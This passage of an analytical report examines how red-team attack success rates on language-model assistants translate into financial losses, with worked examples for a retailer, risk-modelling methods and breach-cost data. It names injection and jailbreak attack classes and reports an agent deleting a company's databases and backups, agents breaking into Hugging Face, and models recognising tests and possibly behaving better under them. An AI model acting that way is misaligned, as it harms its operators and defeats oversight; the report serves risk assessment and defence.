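| Hidden instructions | $1,000 / $20,000 / $200,000 | $73,310 | $8,856 | $73,043 | $73,048 |
| Instructions in message | $1,000 / $10,000 / $150,000 | $53,718 | $94 | $53,682 | $53,613 |
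| Repeating strings | $100 / $1,000 / $10,000 | $2,863 | $3,021 | $2,807 | $2,894 |
| Model-written attacks | $500 / $5,000 / $100,000 | $2,598 | $3,838 | $1,208 | $2,624 |
| **Total expected loss** | | **$313,712** | **$18,966** | **$134,425** | **$312,256** |
| **Return on control** | | | **9.83** | **5.97** | **0.05** |

Return on control is the reduction in expected loss divided by the cost of the control. Each of the three controls is assumed to cost $30,000 a year. Access control reduced the total expected loss by $294,746, so each dollar spent on it saved about $9.82, before subtracting that dollar.

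A reader can check the expected losses by hand. The average of a triangular distribution is the sum of its three values divided by three, which is $185,000 for personal data. Multiplying by 98% gives about $181,300, close to the simulated $181,223. The simulation was therefore unnecessary for the expected losses or the returns, but it was useful for the loss exceedance curves, which fell sharply for the attacks that a control stopped and barely moved for the others.

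Checking by hand also shows no benefit from the output filter in this configuration, although Moulton and colleagues call its benefit marginal. Attacks in four classes succeeded equally often with and without the filter, and those in the fifth succeeded slightly more often with it, so the expected loss can't have fallen. The reported saving of $1,456 is random variation between simulations.

### What the return depends on

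The largest gap in the study is attack frequency. Each trial simulates a single attack, so the $313,712 is the expected cost of five attacks, one from each class. Moulton and colleagues divide the saving by a yearly cost, which makes sense only if each class of attack happens exactly once a year. If every success cost the same, access control would return about $98 per dollar spent if each class happened ten times a year, but only 49 cents if each happened once in 20 years. Access control breaks even if each class happens about once in ten years, and redaction if each happens about once in six. For the same reason, their curves show the chance that one attack costs more than a given amount, not the chance that a company loses that much in a year.

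Adding the five classes together may also count some losses twice. For example, an attacker could well use instructions in a message to extract personal data, and the loss from that one incident could be counted in two classes.

Moulton and colleagues took the loss ranges from IBM's 2024 report on the cost of data breaches. They don't explain how they used breach costs to estimate the loss when a model is made to repeat a string, and the round numbers look more like judgement than measurement. The maximum affects the average most, so raising it for personal data from $500,000 to $1 million would nearly double the expected loss for that class. A triangular distribution also excludes any loss above its maximum, even though rare, very large losses are the main reason for drawing a loss exceedance curve. With the $500,000 maximum, if an attacker took all 100,000 lines of the document store, the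 estimated loss could not exceed $5 a line.

The attack counts come from Garak's own judges, except for personal data, where Moulton and colleagues wrote and checked the judge themselves. In tests by Erez and colleagues, Garak's default judges matched the reference labels only 72% of the time. The finding that access control stopped all 500 messages telling the model to follow new instructions particularly needs checking. Moulton and colleagues say they modelled the control by making the personal records unavailable and leaving the rest of the service unchanged. This would stop leaks of those records, but it's hard to see why it would stop all of those messages. Elsewhere they describe the control as denying or rewriting requests that fail the policy. That could explain the result, but it might also block honest requests, which they didn't test.

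This affects the ranking of the controls. Without the two classes that involve planted instructions, access control and redaction would have nearly the same return, at 5.89 and 5.97. Access control's whole advantage therefore comes from those two classes, and nobody reports having checked their labels.

Other results depend on the number of tests. Neither access control nor redaction let through any of the 50 attempts on personal data, so the remaining loss of about $3,500 comes entirely from the Laplace estimate. With no successes in 500 attempts, the estimated loss would have been about $370. The 95% upper bound for 50 attempts would give about $10,800.

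The equal price of $30,000 was a simplification, chosen so that differences in return would reflect only the reduction in loss. In practice, prices and side effects would differ. The study tested the extreme case, in which nobody can reach the data. But some of a company's staff need its records, and a policy that lets them in will also let in an attacker who has taken over one of their accounts.

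Despite these problems, the study is a good template because it publishes its inputs. The retailer could redo the calculation in a spreadsheet with its own attack frequencies, costs and human-checked counts.

### From capability tests to harm in society

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, describes a similar calculation, but for estimating how much damage criminals and hostile states could do across society with the help of a language model. The method has six steps.

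They begin by choosing scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories for cybercrime allow 560 combinations, so they keep the ones that are plausible, historically common or likely to change most with AI. In the second step they break each scenario into four parts: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They split the chance of success further into the stages of an attack. If an attacker has to complete every stage, the chances multiply:

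P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If several independent paths lead to the same outcome, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the chance that all of them fail.

The third step is to estimate every part assuming attackers don't use language models. This baseline relies on historical records and expert review. To test the review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three.

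In the fourth step, the team chooses indicators of what a model can do, and in the fifth it asks experts to translate those indicators into risk. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if a given benchmark task were the hardest one its model could solve. The experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then revise them. This can take a month of part-time work for one scenario, so the team also had a language model play five experts. The model's estimates closely tracked those of one of two human groups. The final step uses Monte Carlo simulation to combine everything into an estimate of yearly harm.

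Red-team results could serve as indicators, but Murray and colleagues used benchmarks. They consider red teaming more comprehensive than benchmarking, but it costs more, and its results apply to one model and soon go out of date.

A company can't use the output as an estimate of its own loss. In SaferAI's scenarios, a criminal uses the language model against someone else, while in the retailer's case the model is the target and the retailer bears the loss. The retailer's loss can also be larger or smaller than the overall harm. A wrongful refund costs the retailer money, but the fraudster gains the same amount. A leaked address may cost the retailer little but put the customer in danger. An expected loss of $18,000 therefore doesn't measure how much harm the assistant does to other people.

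The retailer can still use the structure, counting attackers and attempts per attacker separately. This would have prevented the confusion between 60 successes and 31 successful customers. It also separates two ways fraud could grow, since a trick that spreads online leads more customers to attempt it, and a program that writes messages lets each customer try more often.

Murray and colleagues aim for statements such as "there is an X% chance of more than $Y in yearly damage." But their simulation includes only the experts' uncertainty about each part, not random variation from year to year, so its output is best read as a range for the average yearly harm. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates the total where a few disasters cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately.

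### Do more steps make a better estimate?

Each part of a risk that is estimated separately adds a chance to be wrong, even though breaking the risk down feels rigorous. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a true success chance of 80%, and an expert estimates 70% for each. The expert is off by only 10 percentage points on each stage, but multiplying the five estimates gives the whole attack a 17% chance of success, when the true figure is 33%.

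A critic of SaferAI's models made a stronger version of this objection in an online discussion. The critic argued that if experts know a model well, asking them directly for the yearly damage would probably give a better answer than multiplying many narrow estimates. An expert who thinks about the whole problem can account for effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as attackers trying more often if an attack turns out to be profitable and victims improving their defences once losses become serious. Agreement on the narrow questions may also be misleading, because the main disagreement could be over how the parts fit together.

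Krys, who works on the models, replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. Experts answering a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or are interpreting the question differently. Krys also cited research from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking up a question improved the estimates, but conceded that it was old and might not apply here. He was unsure whether the estimates are still better once the parts are recombined. SaferAI hasn't compared this approach with asking the broad question directly, for lack of time and money, though he would like to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones.

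Krys's better argument is that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. If two managers at the retailer estimate next year's loss at $5,000 and $50,000, they can't settle the disagreement from the totals alone. Once they write down their inputs, they may find that they disagree only about the number of hostile attempts, which the retailer can count.

That is a good reason to write the parts down, but it isn't evidence that the product is accurate. The critic is probably right about how attackers respond to profit. A retailer could easily make this mistake by multiplying last year's number of attempts by this year's success rate. If a new trick doubles the success rate, attempts won't stay at 2,000 for long.

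How far to split depends on the available evidence. Murray and colleagues stop splitting when there are data on the result of a step but not on how it comes about. The retailer's 20%, for example, could be the product of a 50% chance that the payment leaves before staff review it and a 40% chance that the retailer can't recover the money. If the retailer can measure both chances, it can consider two different repairs, an earlier review and a better recovery process. If it has only a record of how many wrongful refunds ended in a loss, it should use that figure without splitting it.

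It also helps to ask a few experienced fraud staff to estimate the total before they see the calculation. If they say $200,000 and the calculation gives $18,000, either they have overlooked something or the calculation has left something out.

### Which input to measure next

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the expected loss changes when an input changes. The simplest form moves one input from its lowest plausible value to its highest and holds the others fixed. In the table, only the range for the success rate comes from the retailer's test, and the other ranges are invented.

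| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Yearly loss with other inputs fixed | Overall range if the retailer knew this input exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile attempts a year | 2,000 | 500 to 8,000 | $4,500 to $72,000 | $4,000 to $81,000 |
| Success rate | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% | $8,400 to $38,400 | $2,700 to $120,000 |
| Successes that lead to a loss | 20% | 10% to 40% | $9,000 to $36,000 | $2,600 to $123,000 |
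| Cost of a loss | $1,500 | $500 to $4,500 | $6,000 to $54,000 | $3,200 to $101,000 |

When all four inputs are uncertain, the expected annual loss is between about $2,300 and $139,000. The overall ranges are based on three assumptions: the errors are independent, each input's range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, and an estimate is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it.

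Even if the retailer ran enough red-team tests to know the success rate exactly, the range would shrink only to between $2,700 and $120,000. Counting the attempts would narrow it much more. Murray and colleagues similarly expect that, in their own models, estimates of quantities will usually need more work than estimates of probabilities, because quantities, unlike probabilities, aren't capped at 1.

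Measuring an input more precisely is worth paying for only if the result could change a decision, so the input with the widest range isn't always the one to measure. Suppose a new filter would cost $10,000 a year and halve the loss. It pays for itself if the loss is above $20,000. With the other inputs at their best guesses, the loss reaches that level at about 2,200 hostile attempts a year. This is very close to the current guess of 2,000, so a better count could easily change the decision. If the filter cost $100,000 a year, the loss would have to reach $200,000 to justify it, and on these figures no plausible number of attempts would produce a loss that large.

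The retailer already has most of the data it needs for the count, because the assistant's conversations are recorded. Staff can look for hostile attempts the way testers check a judge's verdicts, by reading the conversations that ended in a refund or triggered the filter and then a random sample of the rest. If they counted 6,000 attempts, the expected loss would be $54,000 and the filter would save $27,000 a year. The filter would then be worth buying unless the retailer's other inputs were too high by a combined factor of 2.7 or more. The cost per loss is the input most likely to be that far off, so the retailer would check its finance records next.

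## What have AI failures cost organisations, and do test results predict them?

The retailer's finance records will show how much it wrongly refunded, but refunds may be the smallest part of an incident's cost. Only some of the other costs leave records.

| Kind of harm | Example for the retailer | How to price it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | Refunds and goods that fraudsters keep | Payment and stock records |
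| Response and repair | Investigating, fixing the assistant, telling customers | Invoices, and staff hours if anyone logs them |
| Legal liability | Compensation for a customer whose address leaked | Judgments and legal bills afterwards, a lawyer's opinion beforehand |
| Regulatory penalty | A fine for the same leak | The regulator's decision afterwards, similar cases beforehand |
| Interrupted work | Switching the assistant off for three days | Logs show how long; the value of lost sales is an estimate |
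| Lost customers or trust | Shoppers who go elsewhere | Mostly judgement |

The last two rows are hard to estimate even after the event, because the retailer has to guess what would have happened otherwise. If 350 customers close their accounts in a normal month and 370 do so in the month after a leak, the leak may have caused the 20 extra closures, or the month may have been slightly unusual.

### Cases with and without a price

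One of the few exact costs of an AI failure on public record is small. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay a passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars (650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees). The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada's policy ruled out applications after travel. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal disagreed, saying that a company is responsible for all the information on its website.

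The order doesn't include the staff time spent on months of emails and a legal defence, or any bookings lost because of the publicity. Moffatt asked an ordinary question and got a wrong answer, which an attack success rate wouldn't count because there was no attacker. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model.

Larger incidents often have no published cost. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases and their backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The newest surviving copy was three months old. This case involved no attacker either, and the agent's access token gave it too many permissions.

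Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* lists rogue agents that hacked into websites among recent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a US senator opened an inquiry. Both are costs to OpenAI, but putting a price on the pause would require estimating how much money a two-week delay to an unreleased model lost the company.

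Some large losses that people attribute to AI have little to do with the victim's own AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine cites the $25.6 million that the company Arup lost to fraudsters who used deepfakes. Red teaming Arup's chatbots would not have predicted that loss, because the fraudsters deceived a person.

A vulnerability causes a direct loss only when somebody exploits it on a live system that has something worth taking, or triggers it by accident. Until then, the owner only spends time investigating and repairing it. In the hijacking contest that CAISI analysed, attackers succeeded against agents built on all 13 models, but there were no victims. However, "no known loss" can also mean that nobody looked. If the retailer's testers find that the assistant gives out addresses, the retailer should search its old conversations for customers who received one. If it reports that no loss occurred,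 it should say whether it did this search.

### The IBM breach survey

The best-known figures on breach costs come from an annual survey that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes. In the latest survey, which covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, the average breach cost $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). Breaches involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

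A cost per loss of $5.89 million is far too high for the retailer, whose typical loss is a wrongful refund. With 12 losses a year, that figure would raise its expected annual loss from $18,000 to about $71 million.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers breaches far larger than a single leaked address. Its average cost excludes very small and very large breaches, and those in the 2025 study ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 compromised records. IBM also warns against using its cost per record for breaches of millions of records. Because every organisation in the sample had a breach, the survey can't show how often breaches happen.

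The costs are partly estimates. In interviews, managers marked each cost on a number line instead of supplying accounts, and estimated indirect and opportunity costs separately. The value of lost customers is an extrapolation. In the 2026 study, lost business and the work of detecting and escalating breaches made up 63% of the total, so much of the average comes from the harm that is hardest to price.

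IBM discloses that the researchers chose organisations by judgement, so margins of error don't apply. They didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part had different costs, and they believe the sample leans towards companies with mature security programmes. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports the same limits for the 2026 edition and points out that IBM sells the kinds of product the findings favour. Each year's sample is also new, so the 12% rise in the average since 2025 may partly reflect which companies took part.

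The prompt-injection figure is probably based on few cases. Emerging Europe reports that 21% of the organisations, or about 126, had a security incident involving an AI model or application, and that the two most common types of incident accounted for 27% each. If each 27% is a share of those 126, at most about 34 organisations reported prompt injection.

With so few cases, prompt injection could look expensive just because more of the affected organisations were American. American breaches cost an average of $11.5 million, more than twice the global figure. If American organisations made up 11% of the 2026 sample, as they did in 2025, the rest averaged about $4.2 million. A group that was 23% American, or about eight of 34 organisations instead of about four, would then average $5.89 million even if prompt injection added nothing to the cost of a breach.

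An average can also be far from a typical loss. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses a dataset of over 12,000 cyber events in which the median data breach cost $170,000. IBM's average is nearly 30 times as high. The gap has several causes, including the years between the studies and IBM's exclusion of very small breaches, but a few huge losses alone can produce a gap that large. For example, nine breaches costing $170,000 each and one costing $48 million average about $5 million. Estimating an expected annual loss still requires an average, because the median doesn't reflect the size of the largest losses, but it should be the average for companies like the retailer.

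### Incident databases and insurers

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect individual cases, largely from press reports. They are useful for learning how systems fail, and the retailer could search them for scenarios its testers hadn't considered. They are much less useful for estimating how often systems fail. The Air Canada case is public because the airline refused a claim for $880 and the passenger went to a tribunal. If the airline had paid after the first email, probably nobody outside the company would have heard of it.

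Incident databases miss cases, and without a count of the systems in use, their totals also can't show whether AI systems have become less safe. If a database records 15 failures of customer-support assistants one year and 30 the next, the assistants may have become less safe, but companies may also have deployed twice as many of them, or journalists may have become more interested in such failures.

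Insurers should have better records, because policyholders must report a loss to be compensated. Their standard model works like the retailer's simulated year, with a random number of claims of random sizes. But *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) finds that insurers lack enough detailed claims data to apply the usual methods to cyber risk, and that the usual assumptions also fail, for example because claims may arrive together. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon as saying that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error.

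Insurers' policy wording is easier to observe than their claims data. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard wording for much of the US market, released optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy doesn't cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a lawyer said that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write them but didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

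The exclusions are weak evidence that AI has caused large losses. Lam described the technology as creating exposures that nobody had contemplated before, and an insurer may exclude a risk because it can't estimate it. By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, though a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for attacks by an intruder, so they might not cover an accident like the one at PocketOS. The retailer has reason to check its own policies, because it would have to pay for any loss they exclude.

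### Do higher success rates mean higher losses?

Insurers that do cover AI often price policies using simulated tests of how likely the system is to make mistakes, according to Hindustan Times. This makes sense only if test results predict losses. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether systems with higher attack success rates later have more incidents or costlier ones.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the attack success rate to a surrogate endpoint in medicine. A trial of a heart drug may measure blood pressure because strokes take years to appear, but the result is useful to patients only if lowering blood pressure with that drug also prevents strokes. The attack success rate is a surrogate for loss, and researchers haven't yet checked whether lowering it reduces losses.

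The closest evidence is about how models behave rather than financial losses. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's pre-release checks forecast its models' behaviour after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team measured the new model's real conversations in the same way.

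They compared this simulation with a more traditional test made of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. When the real rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The traditional test did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. The traditional test covered only nine kinds of misbehaviour, and the comparison seems to involve three releases, so these percentages probably come from 27 cases at most.

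The simulation also made large errors. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It predicted that 1.7 of every 100,000 replies would present a calculation done in the browser as a web search, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product.

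This is a reason for caution about using difficult prompts as predictors, but it applies only indirectly to red teaming. The study measured misbehaviour in ordinary consumer chats, where few users are attackers, and attack success rates were never meant to predict that. Another limitation is that OpenAI tested its own method on its own models. One of the study's other results applies more widely. A language model asked to tell tests from real use classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. If the system being red teamed can also tell the difference, and behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured attack success rate will be too low.

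Kaur found that in two popular sets of harmful test prompts, the prompts within each set were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the test prompts could still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

A test can predict differences in loss only if it separates weak systems from strong ones. Kaur writes q₁ for the chance that a testing campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ for the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A campaign that fails multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

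(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, the odds fall to a ninth, but if both are 90%, the odds don't change, however impressive the attack looks. Most of the final success rates in Dimino and colleagues' financial test were too close together to predict which model would cost a bank more.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined four benchmarks of agent safety and found that the same model versions ranked differently depending on the benchmark. When two benchmarks rank a pair of systems in opposite orders for safety, at least one of them would wrongly predict which system leads to greater losses.

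### Why a sound test may predict losses poorly

Even a perfectly measured success rate is only one of the inputs to a loss. The figures for these two shops are invented:

| | Bookshop | Electronics shop |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 6% | 1% |
| Hostile attempts a year | 500 | 20,000 |
| Successes that lead to a loss | 10% | 50% |
| Average loss | $40 | $900 |
| Expected annual loss | $120 | $90,000 |

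The bookshop's assistant is six times as easy to fool, but the electronics shop loses 750 times as much. Thieves try the electronics shop more often because they prefer laptops to paperbacks. The bookshop's staff also approve most refunds by hand, while the electronics shop lets its assistant pay them straight away.

If all four inputs varied independently between companies and by similar proportions, differences in the success rate would explain roughly a quarter of the variation in expected loss, measured on a logarithmic scale. If each of the other three inputs varied twice as much as the success rate on that scale, the success rate would explain about 8%. It would explain even less of the variation in actual losses in any single year, because luck also affects those.

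The inputs may not be independent, either. A company whose model does well in tests may trust it with larger refunds. The systems with the lowest attack success rates could then have some of the highest losses, even if the tests accurately measured how easy each system was to fool.

Many losses also come from parts of the organisation that the test didn't cover. IBM found that AI-related breaches often began with compromised connections to other software, vulnerable applications or badly configured cloud services. The retailer's testers, who used only the chat window, would have missed all of these.

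### A study that could answer the question

A group of companies could settle much of the question of whether test results predict losses by measuring how often attacks on each assistant succeed just before launch. They would use the same attack budget, the same standard of success and a judge whose verdicts people had checked on each system. After launch, they would log hostile attempts, what the assistant had permission to do, which actions staff reviewed, and every loss. They would also need to read a random sample of conversations at each company, because otherwise the companies with the worst monitoring would report the fewest incidents and look the safest.

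The researchers could then check whether the success rate in testing predicts the share of real attempts that succeed. If it does, they could check whether it also predicts losses among companies with similar numbers of attempts and similar permissions. If the first prediction failed, it would mean that the test attacks were unlike real ones, and the researchers would need better attacks. If only the second failed, it would mean that exposure and controls mattered more than the success rate.

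The failure rate must come from the version that customers used. If a company measures a rate of 12%, repairs the assistant and launches it at 2%, comparing the 12% with later losses would make a useful test look worthless because the company acted on it.

A study of serious incidents would have to be large. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* gives the frequency of data breaches at information firms as about 1.5% a year. Suppose assistants that did well in testing had breaches at this rate, and those that did badly had them at twice the rate. By the usual sample-size formula, a study would need about 1,500 deployments in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and there would be about 70 breaches in total. Wrongful refunds would be much easier to study, because one busy shop could have dozens in a year.

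Insurers are probably best placed to collect data on whether test results predict losses. The AIUC-1 certificate already requires thousands of simulated attacks before a customer can insure an AI agent, so the company behind it could compare the results with later claims. But claims leave out losses that customers absorb themselves, and a company that sells certificates would have little reason to publish a finding that its certificates don't predict anything. An outside researcher would need access to both the test records and the claims.

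## How should an organisation use red-team numbers in its decisions?

Nobody has shown that attack success rates predict losses across companies. The retailer still has to decide whether to launch its assistant, which model to buy and how much to spend on protecting it, and it needs different numbers for each decision.

### A rule for release

Before testing starts, the retailer should set the highest success rate it will tolerate, based on the loss it is willing to bear. Suppose managers will accept an expected loss of $24,000 a year from wrongful refunds. With the same inputs as before (2,000 hostile attempts, 20% of successes leading to a loss, $1,500 per loss), the expected loss is $600,000 times the success rate, so the highest tolerable rate is 4%.

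The testers achieved 5 of 150 refund goals, or 3.3%, so the assistant passes if the 4% limit applies to the measured rate. But the retailer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 6.9%, and a rate of 6.9% would cost about $41,000 a year. The rule should require this upper bound to be below 4%, which means the assistant fails.

A rule that uses the measured rate also rewards small tests. An assistant with a true rate of 6% has a 46% chance of passing a 30-attack test by succumbing to at most one attack. It couldn't pass that test under the upper-bound rule, because the bound is 9.5% even if all 30 attacks fail.

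Once engineers have repaired the five faults, the testers need new goals. This table shows the most successes the rule allows and how often assistants with different true rates would pass:

| New refund goals | Most successes allowed | Passes if true rate is 1% | Passes if 2% | Passes if 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 56% | 20% | 2% |
| 300 | 6 | 97% | 61% | 4% |
| 600 | 15 | over 99% | 85% | 3% |

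The rule rarely passes a bad assistant, whatever the size of the test, but with a small test it also blocks many good ones. A team that is confident in its assistant therefore has a reason to pay for more testing. These figures assume that the goals are independent and the verdicts are correct.

Kaur derives a release threshold from the relative costs of two errors. If releasing an unsafe system would cost L times as much as an unnecessary delay, the owner should release only when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to L. If L is 100 and the odds start even, testing must cut them a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "acceptable" means half that, and 92,097 if "unsafe" means 0.01%. For failures that are both rare and disastrous, the retailer would do better to remove the system's ability to cause them than to test for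 them.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends setting hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, then choosing the most useful system that stays within them. It reports that many teams tolerate a catastrophic rate below 0.1% on high-risk scenarios. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets that cap takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, so 200 tests are not enough.

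### When the assistant's powers change

The tolerable rate depends on what the assistant can do, even if the model stays the same:

| Change | New input | Tolerable rate | Does a bound of 6.9% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4% | No |
| Lower refund limit | Average loss of $500 | 12% | Yes |
| Higher refund limit | Average loss of $3,000 | 2% | No |
| Refunds paid before staff review | 60% of successes lead to a loss | 1.3% | No |

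The retailer could launch the existing assistant now with a lower refund limit. Raising the limit would probably also attract more fraudsters, and if attempts doubled, the tolerable rate would fall from 2% to 1%. To let the assistant pay before staff review, the retailer would need to test about 224 new goals without a successful attack.

A new permission may also need a new test. If the retailer lets the assistant change delivery addresses, the old rate does not measure how often thieves could redirect a parcel, because the earlier test did not include that attack.

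### Choosing between suppliers

To choose between two models, the retailer should build its assistant on each, with its own instructions, tools and filters, and compare how often attacks with the same goals succeed. Both tests need the same attack budget and a judge that people have checked on each model's replies.

Published rates seldom replace this. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number of harmful ones, so a buyer couldn't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

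Small differences are expensive to detect. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. On the retailer's figures, that half a percentage point is worth $3,000 a year, which is probably less than the test would cost. The retailer could reasonably treat two suppliers this close as equal on security and choose on price or service. A gap between 3% and 12% would be worth $54,000 a year, and a test with 150 goals per supplier would usually detect it.

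### Paying for a safeguard

The useful measure of a safeguard is the money it saves minus its price and the cost of turning away honest customers. The return on a control usually leaves out that last cost. With 6,000 hostile attempts a year, the $10,000 filter saved $27,000, a net gain of $17,000. Suppose the assistant also handles 100,000 honest refund requests a year, and each wrongful refusal costs $30 in staff time and lost custom. If the filter wrongly refuses an extra 0.5% of those requests, that costs $15,000 and reduces the net gain to $2,000. The filter loses money if the extra refusals exceed about 0.57% of honest requests.

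The retailer therefore needs to test honest requests with and without the filter. It can take them from old conversations that staff have decided, so collecting them takes little work. But if the filter wrongly refused none of 300 requests, that would rule out only wrongful-refusal rates above about 1%, which would cost $30,000 a year. Ruling out a net loss would take about 530 requests with no wrongful refusals.

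Filters usually have a threshold the owner can adjust, and the setting with the lowest attack success rate may be the wrong one. In an extreme case from *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026), a stricter threshold cut the share of attacks that got past a guardrail from 68.7% to 10.0%, but raised wrongful blocks in normal use from 26.0% to 70.7%.

### Tracking change over time

To track one assistant over time, the retailer can rerun its frozen attacks and add fresh ones, as the test record allows. It should decide in advance how large a change in the results will trigger an investigation, or people will come up with an explanation for every rise and fall.

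If the true success rate is 3% and the retailer attacks 200 goals every month, an alarm set at 12 successes would go off by chance in about 2% of months, or once every four or five years. If the rate doubled, the alarm would have only a slightly better than even chance of going off in any one month. The retailer would need larger tests to detect the change sooner. Results obtained with a different judge or attack budget belong in a new series.

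### When the rate becomes a target

If a manager's bonus depends on getting the attack success rate below 4%, there are easier ways to do it than making the assistant safer. Engineers can train it on the test attacks. Testers can add goals that attacks never achieve, and adding 200 of these to a 200-goal test would turn 3% into 1.5%. The assistant can refuse every difficult request, including honest ones. The team can also keep testing until it passes. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 4% has about a 4% chance of passing the test of 300 goals, but about a 35% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

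None of this requires dishonesty. An engineer who fixes exactly the failures in last month's report is doing the job.

Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, sampling method and decision criteria before testing, and that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access. The retailer can do this on a small scale by having someone outside the product team choose the mix of goals, keep them private, and log every test, including the failed ones. The release rule should also cap wrongful refusals, so that a system that refuses everything fails.

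### The case for acting on one failure

If one message makes the assistant reveal any customer's address, the retailer should repair the fault whatever the overall success rate in testing. An attacker who learns of the message will send it rather than pick at random from the testers' list. The message may account for only one goal in a 200-goal test, or 0.5%, and still work every time. Even if it works only once in 50 tries on average, a program that sends it 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success.

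Rates also cover only what people thought to count. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had completed over 80 operations on more than 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from them that human judgement is crucial. In one operation, a model that could read images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity but often complied when the instructions were written on a picture. Engineers could tell from this where to look, and a percentage would have added little.

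In other operations, testers played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or was considering self-harm. A reply in these conversations can be harmful without breaking any rule that a judge could apply, and the team was still writing guidelines with psychologists and doctors. Bullwinkel and colleagues find language models adequate for spotting hate speech but less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team relies on specialists. They also think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, but an attack success rate counts only the attacker's case.

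Having to lower a rate can also draw testers away from discovery. They will spend their time on the 200 known goals, and nobody will try anything new, such as the picture.

I find this persuasive about what should start a repair, but it doesn't settle how to run a programme. 

No model in CAISI's contest withstood every attack, so if the retailer had to repair every failure before launch, it would never launch. A team with 40 findings and money for ten repairs has to compare how often each attack works and how much it would cost the business. The team also needs to run the attacks repeatedly to tell whether a repair worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves value automation partly because it lets them estimate how likely a failure is.

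Kaur calculates that one successful attack in 520 prompts favours a true failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by nearly seven to one, because a system that failed 1% of the time would average about five. That one success also proves that the failure is possible, which no number of clean results could rule out. The retailer can therefore accept the rate and still fix the fault. For any failure it defines as critical, one reproducible case should be enough to block the launch.

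### When to leave out the rate

A report should give no overall rate if the testers explored freely, if nobody checked the judge, or if the judge's false positive rate is close to the rate it reported. The same applies if the goals don't represent any use the owner cares about.

Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. If one message succeeds, reporting one success in a hundred would make the system look strong even though the expert broke it on the only try.

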